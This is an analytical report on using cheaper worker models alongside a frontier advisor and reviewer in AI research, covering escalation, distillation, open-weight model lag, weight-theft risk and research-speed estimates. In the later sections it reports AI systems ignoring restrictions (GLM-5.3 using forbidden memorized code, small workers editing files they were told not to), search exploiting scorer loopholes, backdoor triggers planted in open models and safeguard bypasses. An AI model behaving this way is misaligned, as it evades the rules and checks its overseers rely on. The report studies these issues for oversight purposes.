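Models are poor judges of when they need help. In one version of the experiment, the model coordinating the task could decide when to call the advisor. It did so only about once every two tasks, mostly in the last third of the work. This version solved 29% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, about as many as when the advisor was called at random times.

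Anthropic also finds that some workers consult the advisor too rarely, particularly when coding. A short reminder before the second turn raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points but didn't change Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where workers normally first called the advisor at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, presumably because the advisor had little information that early.

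The controller that Sowietzki and colleagues built decides when to ask for advice, instead of leaving that to the worker. It is a table of 24 situations, defined by which of four stages the task is in, whether the latest output shows an error, shows no error or doesn't exist yet, and whether the worker has already had advice. Over about 150 practice runs, the controller tries consulting and not consulting in each situation and records the average score. A solved task counts as 1, and each consultation subtracts a fixed penalty, which was about 0.03 at the standard setting for SWE-bench Verified. The controller therefore consults only where advice seems to raise the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

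Raising the price of each consultation is one way for a laboratory to limit its use of the frontier model. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the price fivefold, consultations per task fell from 2.78 to 1.55, but the success rate also fell, from 48% to 29%.

The simpler fixed rule in the table, which calls the advisor at the start and end of the task and when progress stalls, may do nearly as well as the controller. It trailed the controller by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, within a margin of error of about 11 points, and tied it on Terminal-Bench. Timing still matters, because the controller beat random timing by 20 points on SWE-bench Verified with a similar number of calls. A laboratory could start with the rule and train a controller only for kinds of task that recur often.

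Another fixed schedule is to have the strong model plan every round. Ekne (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, tried this in the board game Risk, with Gemini 3.1 Pro planning each turn and Gemini 3 Flash making the moves. The pair won 8 of 15 games, against 4 for Pro alone and 3 for Flash alone, and cost $2.80 against Pro's $6.28. If all three players were equally good, the pair would still win at least 8 games about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the pair was better. In a further 32 games, Ekne had four models from different companies plan while the same Flash model carried out their plans, and the four won about equally often. Where planners differ this little, a laboratory might not need its best model to do the planning.

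If the advisor is overloaded, Anthropic's tool returns an error and the worker continues without advice. A laboratory that has cut the copies of its strongest model to a minimum would have this problem at busy times, so its workers should wait for advice before important decisions, or at least record that they did not get it.

### Review of finished work

Many of the useful consultations were reviews. On SWE-bench Verified, 54% of the controller's calls came just before the worker submitted its solution. The reviewer reads the task, the solution and the record of how the worker reached it, then writes an assessment. If it finds a problem, the worker gets one more round to fix it.

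Review suits workers because they often fail through poor checking. Sowietzki and colleagues attributed 86% of the unassisted worker's failures on SWE-bench Verified mainly to missing or faulty checking. When advice was timed randomly, 70 such failures remained in 150 runs, and 26 remained when the controller timed it.

However, in 58% of the controller's remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified, the main problem was that the worker did not act on relevant advice it had received. A language model classified the failures, and people checked a sample. The worker could also still submit its solution after a bad review. A laboratory can easily prevent this by refusing to merge code or record a result until the reviewer accepts it.

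Rejecting bad work adds to the strong model's workload, because each rejected piece comes back for another review. Course slides from UT Austin calculate that a review that reads 30,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 10.5 cents on a mid-priced model, including 9 cents for reading. They recommend dividing total cost by the number of results that pass. At that length, a reviewer that accepts one submission in four reads 120,000 tokens for each accepted result. A slightly better worker model might then save more of the strong model's tokens than a shorter review would.

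Checking work takes much less effort than doing it when a program can do most of the checking, as in Anthropic's code-speed exercise. Software can also check every step of a mathematical proof if the worker writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The frontier model then only needs to confirm that the test or formal statement captures what the laboratory wanted, and it can do that once for thousands of submissions.

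An experiment with a subtle mistake is much harder to check. Suppose a worker reports that a new training method beats the old one by two points, but some of the test questions had slipped into the training data, or the worker tuned the new method carefully and left the old one at its default settings. The report would look the same as one from a sound experiment. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to read the code that prepared the data, the settings of both runs and probably the logs, and may have to order a rerun. The review could then use nearly as many frontier tokens as having the frontier model run the experiment itself. A laboratory can't review every result this way, so it would have to limit full audits to results that would change its plans and a random sample for estimating how many errors get through.

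Reviewers also share blind spots with the models they review. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer were more likely to share errors, and larger, more accurate models shared many errors even across developers. A lab's reviewer and workers would usually come from the same model family, and a worker distilled from the frontier model might well have learned its mistakes.

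Repeated review by copies of the same model has limited value because the copies can share blind spots. If one reviewer misses 30% of errors, a second reviewer with independent blind spots would reduce the misses to 9%, but a second copy of the same model might leave them close to 30%. Workers can provide a better check by rerunning an experiment from separately written code, since the two versions are less likely to contain the same bug.

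### Passing on whole tasks

Escalation methods were first developed when most requests were single questions. FrugalGPT, from 2023, tried cheap models first and moved up to a stronger one only if a small scoring model gave the answer a low score. It matched the best single model on some question sets at up to 98% lower cost. RouteLLM, from 2024, used people's preferences between chatbot answers to train a router, which picks a model before any work begins. AutoMix has the small model check its own answer and escalates if the check fails.

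These methods do badly on long tasks. Sowietzki and colleagues ran all three with the same pair of Gemini models. RouteLLM solved 30% of the SWE-bench tasks at 55% of the strong model's cost. Assigning tasks to the two models at random would have solved about 35% for the same money. A bug's description probably reveals little about how hard the bug will be to fix.

The cascades, FrugalGPT and AutoMix, were poor at detecting when the worker had failed. Judging by the number of runs that Sowietzki and colleagues paid for, AutoMix escalated 82% of the τ²-bench tasks to the strong model, although the worker could solve 73% of them, and it cost more in total than using the strong model alone. On Terminal-Bench, where the worker failed 79% of the tasks, AutoMix escalated only 6%. FrugalGPT escalated 3% on Terminal-Bench and 31% on SWE-bench Verified, where the worker failed 82%.

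Even if every failure were detected, the frontier model would have to redo the failed tasks from scratch. With these models, that is 28% of the tasks on τ²-bench and about 80% on the other two sets. Its share of the tokens is probably higher, since the tasks a worker fails tend to be longer. Escalation therefore suits work that a worker nearly always completes and a test can check, such as routine maintenance of experiment code. On harder work, the laboratory pays for the failed attempts, loses the time they took, and still runs the frontier model on most tasks.

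### Many cheap attempts

If a program can score a result, the laboratory can let workers try repeatedly. A worker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores any version of it. The system then repeatedly picks a few good versions from its store, shows them to a language model with their scores, asks it for a change, runs the new version, and stores it with its score. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated proposals at a high rate, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. Among other results, the system found a faster way to run a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

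AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small model on both problems used for the comparison, one on matrix multiplication and one on packing spheres. The strong model's proposals therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't show how few would have been enough, which a laboratory would need to know to set its frontier share. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, also from 2025, adjusts its mix of models during a run, favoring those whose recent proposals brought the most improvement. A laboratory could apply a penalty to each frontier proposal in that calculation, much as the advice controller does for consultations.

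Each call to the frontier model stays small in these searches because the model reads a few programs and their scores instead of a transcript that grows with every step. The laboratory also decides in advance how many calls to allow. The frontier model can also choose which candidates to develop. If it reads only the five best of 1,000 candidates, at 20,000 tokens each, it reads 100,000 tokens for the whole search.

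This design depends on accurate scoring. Suppose the scoring program wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts. If workers succeed 5% of the time, about one in six of the passing candidates is bad. If they succeed 0.5% of the time, two thirds are bad, and the frontier model has to weed them out. Weaker workers therefore need a stricter scorer. Searching through many attempts also tends to turn up any loopholes in the scorer, such as a program that runs fast because it skips part of the calculation. For research ideas with no reliable score, someone has to judge each attempt, and the design becomes a labor-intensive form of review.

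### Matching the design to the task

A laboratory will probably use several of these designs at once. Repeated attempts work well for speeding up code, while a long experiment benefits from advice at the start and review before anyone relies on the result. With any of these designs, the laboratory should log every frontier call and the number of tokens read, since most of the failures below first appear as call rates that look wrong or results that don't hold up later.

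| Design | What triggers a frontier call | Frontier workload | Typical failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The worker asks, or a rule or controller decides | The transcript so far at each call; about 13% to 15% of the strong model's solo cost in the Gemini tests | The worker asks too rarely or too late, or ignores the advice | Few calls per task; advice that changes nothing in the next steps |
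| Review | The worker submits finished work | The work and the evidence behind it, once per submission | The reviewer misses an error, often one it would have made itself | Audits or independent reruns overturn accepted results |
| Escalation | A test, a scoring model or the worker's own check rejects the result | At least the share of tasks the worker fails: 28% to 82% in the Gemini tests | The check accepts bad work or rejects good work | The escalation rate differs widely from the worker's known failure rate |
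| Many attempts | A schedule reserves some proposals for the frontier model, or a score picks out finalists | A number of short calls that the laboratory sets in advance | A candidate exploits a flaw in the scorer | The gain disappears on fresh tests |

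## Choosing and producing the worker models

A laboratory can distill its worker models from the frontier model, use a smaller model from the same family, keep the previous frontier model in service, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run.

A laboratory whose workers are nearly as good as the frontier model loses little research speed, but a thief who copies a worker's weights gets nearly as much as one who copies the frontier model's. The laboratory can run a much weaker worker on thousands of machines without much risk, but can't trust it with as much of the work. How serious this tradeoff is depends on how good the workers need to be and how much better they are than the models a thief can download for free.

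### The four sources compared

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Newer models have overtaken the ones Epoch AI scored in May 2026, but the gaps between those scores still give an idea of how far each kind of worker trails the strongest model.

| Source | Points below the frontier model | Running cost | Secrecy the weights need | Replacement |
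|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from the frontier model | Depends on the size the laboratory picks | Low for a small model | High if it comes close to its teacher | With each new frontier model, if it has to keep pace |
| Smaller model of the same family | 3 to 10 | A fifth to a twentieth per token in the examples above | Depends on its lead over public models | When the family gets a new version |
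| Previous frontier model | 1 to 5 (Claude Opus) | About the same per token | High at first, falling over some months | About every ten weeks (Claude Opus) |
| Public open-weight model | About 8 | 2% to 40% per task in British cyber tests | None | When a better one appears, lately about every two months |

How far smaller models score below larger ones in the same family varies considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points below Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 7.4 points below GPT-5.4, and the even smaller nano scored 9.9 points below it. For comparison, OpenAI took more than eight months to gain the 8.2 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All of these scores are uncertain, and the likely range for GPT-5.4 (153 to 164) overlaps with the range for its mini version (146 to 156).

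The previous frontier model is very capable, but using it as the worker does the least for security. Opus 4.7 scored only 0.9 points above Opus 4.6, so a laboratory that moved its work back to Opus 4.6 would still have been running copies of a model almost as valuable. The switch would also save few chips. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or its successor. The previous model makes more sense when the new one is a big improvement, or when the company already runs many copies of the old one for customers.

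Estimates differ on how far behind public models are. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, since *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private benchmarks might overstate the gap, because people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of the model.

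Public models are cheap to run. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These advertised prices include any seller's margin, so the difference in chip use could be smaller. Gu and Lin tested an even cheaper 27B worker, which they priced at 3.9 cents per million tokens of new input and $1.25 per million of output, about a fiftieth and an eighth of GPT-6.1-Sol's prices. On a long DeepSWE task, the worker added about 10 cents to the 70 cents spent on the frontier model.

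A laboratory doesn't control the supply of public models. Z.ai released four versions of GLM-5 between February and August 2026, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has been moving toward closed releases and that Meta has wavered on open ones. Nobody can withdraw a model that the laboratory has already downloaded, so if releases paused, it would still have workers, though they would become outdated.

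### How distillation works

The laboratory starts by collecting tasks like the ones the worker will do, such as finding the cause of a failed training run. The frontier model does them in the harness the worker will use, and the laboratory saves the transcripts, including the reasoning and the tool calls. A program then discards transcripts that ended in a wrong answer or a failed test.

Next, the laboratory takes a small model that has already learned language and code from general training, and trains it to predict each token that the frontier model wrote. If the frontier model wrote *T* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*_T, training adjusts the small model's weights to reduce

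−(1/*T*) Σ log *q*(*x*ₜ | everything before *x*ₜ)

where *q* is the probability that the small model assigned to the token the frontier model actually chose. A perfect imitator that always gave that token a probability of 1 would score zero. A laboratory that owns the frontier model can also save the probabilities it gave to the tokens it didn't choose, so that the small model learns more from each position. An outsider who collects only the text can't do this.

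Besides imitation, a model typically needs reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, according to Epoch AI. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage can use a lot of chips, but if programs score the attempts, it adds nothing to the frontier model's load.

The student's size limits what it can learn. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with students of various sizes trained on its outputs. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, out of a far larger total. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

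| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of the MATH score of its teacher, R1, but lost most of R1's ability on GPQA. Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions scores about 25%, so R1 was 46.5 points above chance and the student only 8.8. A laboratory can therefore expect a small distilled worker to do well at a practiced skill and badly at anything that needs broad knowledge. Epoch AI mentions the same weakness in OpenAI's mini models, which it also treats as distilled.

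Even the 32-billion-weight student lost more than 2% on all three of these tests, so the results don't support a much more optimistic claim by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025). In *Position*, they propose that companies publish small distilled versions of their frontier models, and say that techniques such as distillation can shrink models of a trillion weights with a loss of less than 2%. That may hold for some narrow tests.

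### What distillation demands of the frontier model

The laboratory has to run the frontier model to produce training text. If it wants *N* tokens, keeps a fraction *f* of what the model writes, and a replica writes *r* tokens per second, one replica needs *N* / (86,400 × *f* × *r*) days. The table uses *r* = 10,000 and *f* = 1. The last column spreads the work over the ten weeks between recent Claude Opus models.

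| Training text | Where the figure comes from | Time on one replica | Average number of replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | Epoch AI's figure for distilling R1 | 4.6 days | 0.07 |
| 10 billion tokens | A round assumption | 11.6 days | 0.17 |
| 100 billion tokens | What MiniMax, a Chinese company, may have collected from Claude, according to Epoch AI | 116 days | 1.7 |

The writing speed is an assumption, and the actual speed depends on the model, the chips and how many requests a replica handles at once. At 2,500 tokens per second, every figure in the last two columns would be four times as large. Discarding half the transcripts would double those figures. The frontier model also has to read tool results as it works.

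For a large laboratory, this is still a small load. In the earlier example, 30,000 agents needed nine frontier replicas under the arrangement. Distilling a worker from 10 billion tokens every ten weeks would add about 2% to that, and using 100 billion tokens would add about 18%. The work isn't urgent, so the laboratory can schedule it for hours when the replicas are otherwise idle. A small laboratory that needs only one replica might need at most one more, even for 100 billion tokens.

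Cost probably isn't an obstacle either, at least for small workers. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000, including $70,000 to train it from scratch and $12,000 for 1,000 chip-hours of distillation. A worker that also needs extensive reinforcement learning would cost more.

Distillation does create something new to protect, the transcripts used to train the worker. A thief who copied them could train a similar worker, so they need about as much secrecy as the worker itself. They would also be much quicker to smuggle out than the frontier weights. At roughly four characters per token, 10 billion tokens make a text file of about 40 gigabytes, whereas a trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes.

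### What a thief of the worker would gain

Open-weight models are free, so the value of a stolen worker model depends on how much better it is than the best of them. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model of April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5.5 scored 6.6 points higher, Opus 4.6 scored 3.7 higher, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 1 point higher, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 2.9 lower. A thief who stole Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini would therefore have gained little general ability, though the wide margins of error make such close comparisons unreliable. If public benchmarks overstate the ability of open-weight models, the thief would have gained more.

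A thief gains less from stealing a worker as public models catch up with it. If public models trail the frontier by four to eight months, a worker as good as the frontier model of two months ago is worth stealing for another two to six months. A worker at the level of last year's frontier is probably worth little to a thief. A laboratory can therefore compare a worker with the best public model whenever a new one comes out, and relax the worker's protection once the public model has caught up.

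That comparison has to include dangerous abilities, because a model can be mediocre overall and still be unusually good at something like breaking into computers. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

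Open-weight models were much further behind the best models in the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, the next Chinese open-weight model, with the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that required turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 on average. Stealing one of those frontier models would therefore have given a thief far more beyond what public models offered than stealing a worker at the level of Opus 4.6.

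Public models closed part of this gap within weeks. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, and Anthropic tested it on the same Chrome flaws. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview dated from April, and the best closed models had improved since then. In October, Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of half a year earlier, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

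A laboratory shouldn't assume the same lag applies to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities. A worker that trails the frontier by a year in general ability could still be ahead of every public model in one dangerous field, especially if its training included unusual data.

### How much danger a distilled worker inherits

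The tension would ease if a distilled worker kept the teacher's research skill but not its dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 may be an example. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused its developer, Moonshot AI, of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so the outputs available for copying would contain few examples of such attacks.

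If that is right, a laboratory could leave attacks out of its own distillation data and get a safer worker. But the allegation is unproven, and Kimi K3 might be weak at exploits for other reasons.

GLM-5.3 is evidence against relying on such a filter. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from later training, and Z.ai calls the result "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took control of a program in 4% of tasks, whereas GLM-5.2 never did. If training for better coding produced this ability, removing examples of attacks from a coding worker's data would not keep it out.

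Making the model smaller may not remove its attacking skill either. According to Kumari, Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. It combined them into a working attack after eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Finding new flaws is harder, but the result shows that a cheap model can retain a useful part of a larger one's attacking skill.

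A thief can also remove any refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. An attacker who has the weights can also alter the model itself. The laboratory should test a distilled worker with its refusals removed, since this is the version a thief would use.

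No filter can remove the worker's skill at AI research, because the laboratory made the worker for that purpose. A foreign state may want the worker for that same skill. So distillation cannot fully resolve the tension for a worker with strong general research skills, even one that is otherwise harmless.

### How good the workers need to be

For narrow subtasks, the tension may hardly matter. Gu and Lin tested 27B and 2B workers, both with public weights, on long coding tasks. The workers could do little or nothing alone, but they were about equally useful as helpers, although the 2B worker needed 106 calls per task instead of 82. If this result carries over to research, a laboratory could give the searching, reading and test-running to public models, and a thief who copied the entire workforce would gain nothing.

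That result depended on a well-instructed frontier lead, and the two workers may still differ in ways it didn't show, since stronger helpers did better in some of the other experiments. A worker's own ability matters much more in designs where it runs the whole task and asks for advice or submits its work for review. The 27B worker would be a poor choice for these designs because it solved only one task in six on its own. They use the frontier model less than designs where it leads, but they need better workers, whose weights are more likely to be worth stealing.

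One benchmark suggests that public models can also handle some complete research tasks. PostTrainBench asks an agent to fine-tune four language models and measures their improvement on seven benchmarks, which is closer to a laboratory's own work than fixing bugs is. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores of 34.3% for GLM-5.2, 34.1% for Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Fable 5. But Z.ai features PostTrainBench in its marketing, so it may have tuned GLM-5.2 for this kind of task, and a 0.2-point lead over Opus 4.8 is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is better. The task also has a clear score, which many research questions lack.

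A worker model must be trustworthy as well as capable. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code reproduced from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. In research, such a worker might report a published result it remembers instead of the one its experiment produced. Irregular recommends testing how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more autonomy. The company has also seen closed models draw on memorized code, so keeping the weights secret does not solve this problem.

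Software enforces some rules better than instructions do. Gu and Lin's lead was supposed to make the code changes, but the 2B workers edited source files in nine of 50 runs. A laboratory can prevent this by giving workers a read-only copy of the code. It can also have the harness attach the original log to every reported measurement.

The origin of public weights also matters, because a hostile developer could plant a hidden behavior in a model before publishing it. Upadhyay and colleagues describe experiments with small open models in which a hidden trigger set off a planted behavior almost every time. A laboratory that uses public models as workers should therefore run them on its own machines without internet access, which also keeps the research they are given from reaching an outside company.

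The laboratory can sensibly start by trying a public model on each kind of subtask and measuring how much worse the finished work is than with a stronger worker. Where the loss is small, it can run as many public workers as it likes. It can reserve a distilled worker or a smaller model of its own for jobs such as writing difficult code or running long experiments, keeping fewer copies of that model and guarding them more closely.

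## Estimating how much research speed is lost

Whether using weaker models as workers slows research depends on what the laboratory would do otherwise. A laboratory that could run as many copies of its strongest model as it liked would probably lose speed by switching, because delegated tasks take longer and weaker workers may fail more often. A laboratory that has already capped the number of copies can gain speed by adding weaker workers, since many tasks would otherwise wait for a free copy. Only the first comparison measures the speed lost by running fewer copies. A speedup in the second case means that the workers help once a cap is in place, but the cap itself may still slow research considerably.

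Both comparisons also depend on how the laboratory uses the chips it frees. At market prices, Gu and Lin's long coding tasks cost 38% as much in total with a 27B worker as with the frontier model alone. A laboratory that keeps its total compute fixed could therefore use a lot of freed chip time for experiments or extra workers. The estimates below assume that experiments get the same compute under either arrangement and that the freed chips sit idle, so total compute falls. They overstate the loss for a laboratory that uses those chips.

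### A simple model

Take the time that an all-frontier laboratory needs to make some amount of progress, and call it 1. A share *a* of that time goes to AI labor, meaning hours when the project can't move until agents finish reading, coding or analyzing. The rest goes to waiting for experiments and people, which delegation doesn't change. If a delegated task takes *k* times as long and succeeds *r* times as often, and the laboratory redoes failed tasks, the AI labor takes *a* × *k* / *r*. Research speed, relative to the all-frontier laboratory, is then

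speed = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a* × *k* / *r*)

Because *a* is a share of calendar time, not agent-hours, tasks that run in parallel count only if other work has to wait for them.

On Gu and Lin's long coding tasks, the median time rose from 25 to 38 minutes, so *k* is 1.52. The two systems solved the same number of tasks, so *r* is 1. The first row of the table gives the resulting loss of speed, and each other row changes one assumption.

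| Case | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding tasks (*k* = 1.52, *r* = 1) | 34% | 21% | 9% |
| The same, with a tenth fewer successes (*r* = 0.9) | 41% | 26% | 12% |
| Short coding tasks (*k* = 2, *r* = 1) | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| A lead that waits for its workers (*k* = 3.8, *r* = 1) | 74% | 58% | 36% |

The last row uses a result from Samway and colleagues, whose all-Sol teams took 3.8 times as long as Sol alone when the lead delegated every stage and waited for its workers. Weak workers can't explain that delay, because every worker was Sol. Letting the lead continue while its workers ran reduced the ratio to 3.1, and delegating only exploration reduced it to about 2. When the cheaper Luna did the exploring, the ratio was 1.3, which would reduce research speed by 13% at *a* = 0.5. A laboratory may therefore gain more from scheduling the work well than from choosing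 stronger workers.

Two simplifications in the model favor delegation. The model uses median task times, although a few very slow tasks can hold up a project. It also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, although a worker that fails a task once will often fail it again.

### The same cap without workers

Suppose the laboratory may use the frontier model a third as much as before, which is roughly what Gu and Lin's leads needed. Without workers, its AI labor takes three times as long, so at *a* = 0.5 its speed falls to 0.50 of the all-frontier level. With workers, the speed is 0.79, so adding them makes the capped laboratory 59% faster.

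That comparison is too favorable to workers, because the capped laboratory could also improve its agents' habits. Gu and Lin's written instruction cut frontier cost to 60% even when the helpers were copies of the frontier model. With the same instruction, a laboratory could finish 55% as many tasks under the cap, which gives a speed of 0.71. Adding workers would then make it only 12% faster. The instructed all-frontier team also solved 34 tasks, compared with 29 for the others. That difference could be noise, but if it is real, the capped laboratory reaches a speed of 0.78 without any weaker models, and the workers' advantage nearly disappears.

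Workers matter much more under a tight cap. With a frontier share of 6%, as in the code-speed example, the formula gives a laboratory without workers a speed of only 0.11. A real laboratory would do better, since it would save its few frontier replicas for the most valuable tasks and drop or postpone the rest. But it would still lose most of its AI labor, and even mediocre workers could probably replace some of that.

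### What the model leaves out

The formula counts a failure as time lost on one task. A false result that passes review wastes more time, because later work builds on it. Suppose delegation causes extra false results to pass review in 2% of tasks, and each wastes as much project time as ten tasks before someone finds it. The whole project, including experiments, then takes 20% longer, and at *a* = 0.5 the loss rises from 21% to 34%. The 2% and the ten tasks are invented figures, but the example shows that rare errors could slow the project about as much as slower tasks do.

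Leads may also have to wait for a replica. Gu and Lin used their frontier model through OpenAI's public service, so their leads did not compete for a handful of replicas. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is as long as one average job when the server is busy half the time, and as long as nine when it is busy 90% of the time. A replica serves many agents at once and slows down more gradually than this server. But a laboratory that removes replicas until the rest are always busy will lose speed that the measured *k* doesn't include.

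Some ideas might occur only to the stronger model, and only while it is looking at the raw material. A strong researcher reading a training log for one purpose may notice something odd that leads to a different project. A weaker model told to report in 150 words could see the same oddity and leave it out. The coding benchmarks can't measure this loss because their hidden tests fix the goal in advance.

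The laboratory can offset lower quality by running more of the cheaper workers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough way to trade numbers against quality. It multiplies the quantity of AI researchers by a quality factor of *e*^(*γ* × ECI), where ECI is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and *γ* is between about 0.15 and 0.3. If quantity means the number of agents, replacing one frontier agent takes *e*^(*γg*) workers that score *g* points lower. That is 2 to 4.5 workers for a gap of five points, and 3 to 11 for a gap of eight, which is about the frontier model's lead over the best public models. With workers at a fifth to a twentieth of the frontier model's price per token, the laboratory could often afford that many.

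This estimate is probably too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the range for *γ* is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models. The formula also implies that enough weak agents can always replace a strong one. But Gu and Lin's 2B model solved none of 30 long tasks alone, and a hundred copies might well have solved none of them either.

Agents working in parallel also duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the rate of progress as depending on research effort raised to a power *λ*, which is below 1 when such duplication occurs. If *λ* were 0.5, doubling the effort would raise the rate of progress by only 41%. Samway and colleagues' teams also had diminishing returns, with two Luna explorers raising the score 3.2% above Sol working alone and 16 raising it 7.1%.

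### How much of the time goes to AI labor

The loss depends heavily on *a*, and outsiders have little data for estimating it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running models for research. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10% to final training runs. This suggests that experiments are a large part of the process, but it doesn't show how much of the time they take, because a small experiment can hold up a project for a week and a huge one can run while agents work on something else. The estimate also predates the rapid growth in the use of coding agents.

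Economists have debated a closely related question, whether AI research is short of labor or of compute for experiments. One view is that researchers must eventually test their ideas in experiments that need a lot of compute, so extra labor only adds to the experiments waiting for chips. If so, *a* is low, slower AI labor slows research only a little, and the chips that the arrangement frees are valuable. The opposing view is that good researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments carefully and learning from small ones. In that case labor matters more and weakening it slows research more, although extra experiments could compensate for some of the loss.

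In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu found support for both views in the same data. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, which measures how readily one replaces the other, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes. If it is near 0, extra labor is almost useless without extra compute.

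When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, which suggested that the two were good substitutes. But experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. When the researchers instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had not shifted toward labor.

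The data are too limited to decide between these results. The 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimates, but a change in the fraction over time would. They warn that such a change could badly distort the second result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow.

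The dispute has little effect on the estimated loss unless the elasticity is near zero. Suppose that AI does all the labor, that labor and compute matter equally, and that labor becomes 1.52 times slower. With an elasticity of 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's formula for combining the two inputs gives a loss of 18%. With an elasticity of 0.5, their formula becomes the speed model above and gives a loss of 21%. With an elasticity near zero, the loss is very uncertain, ranging from nothing if compute is scarce enough to 34% if labor is the scarce input.

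A laboratory could also go through the logs of its own finished projects and mark the hours when the next step was waiting only on agents' work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They would prefer an experiment that gives teams random amounts of each, but it would be expensive, so they suggest reducing the cost by varying AI labor instead of human labor.

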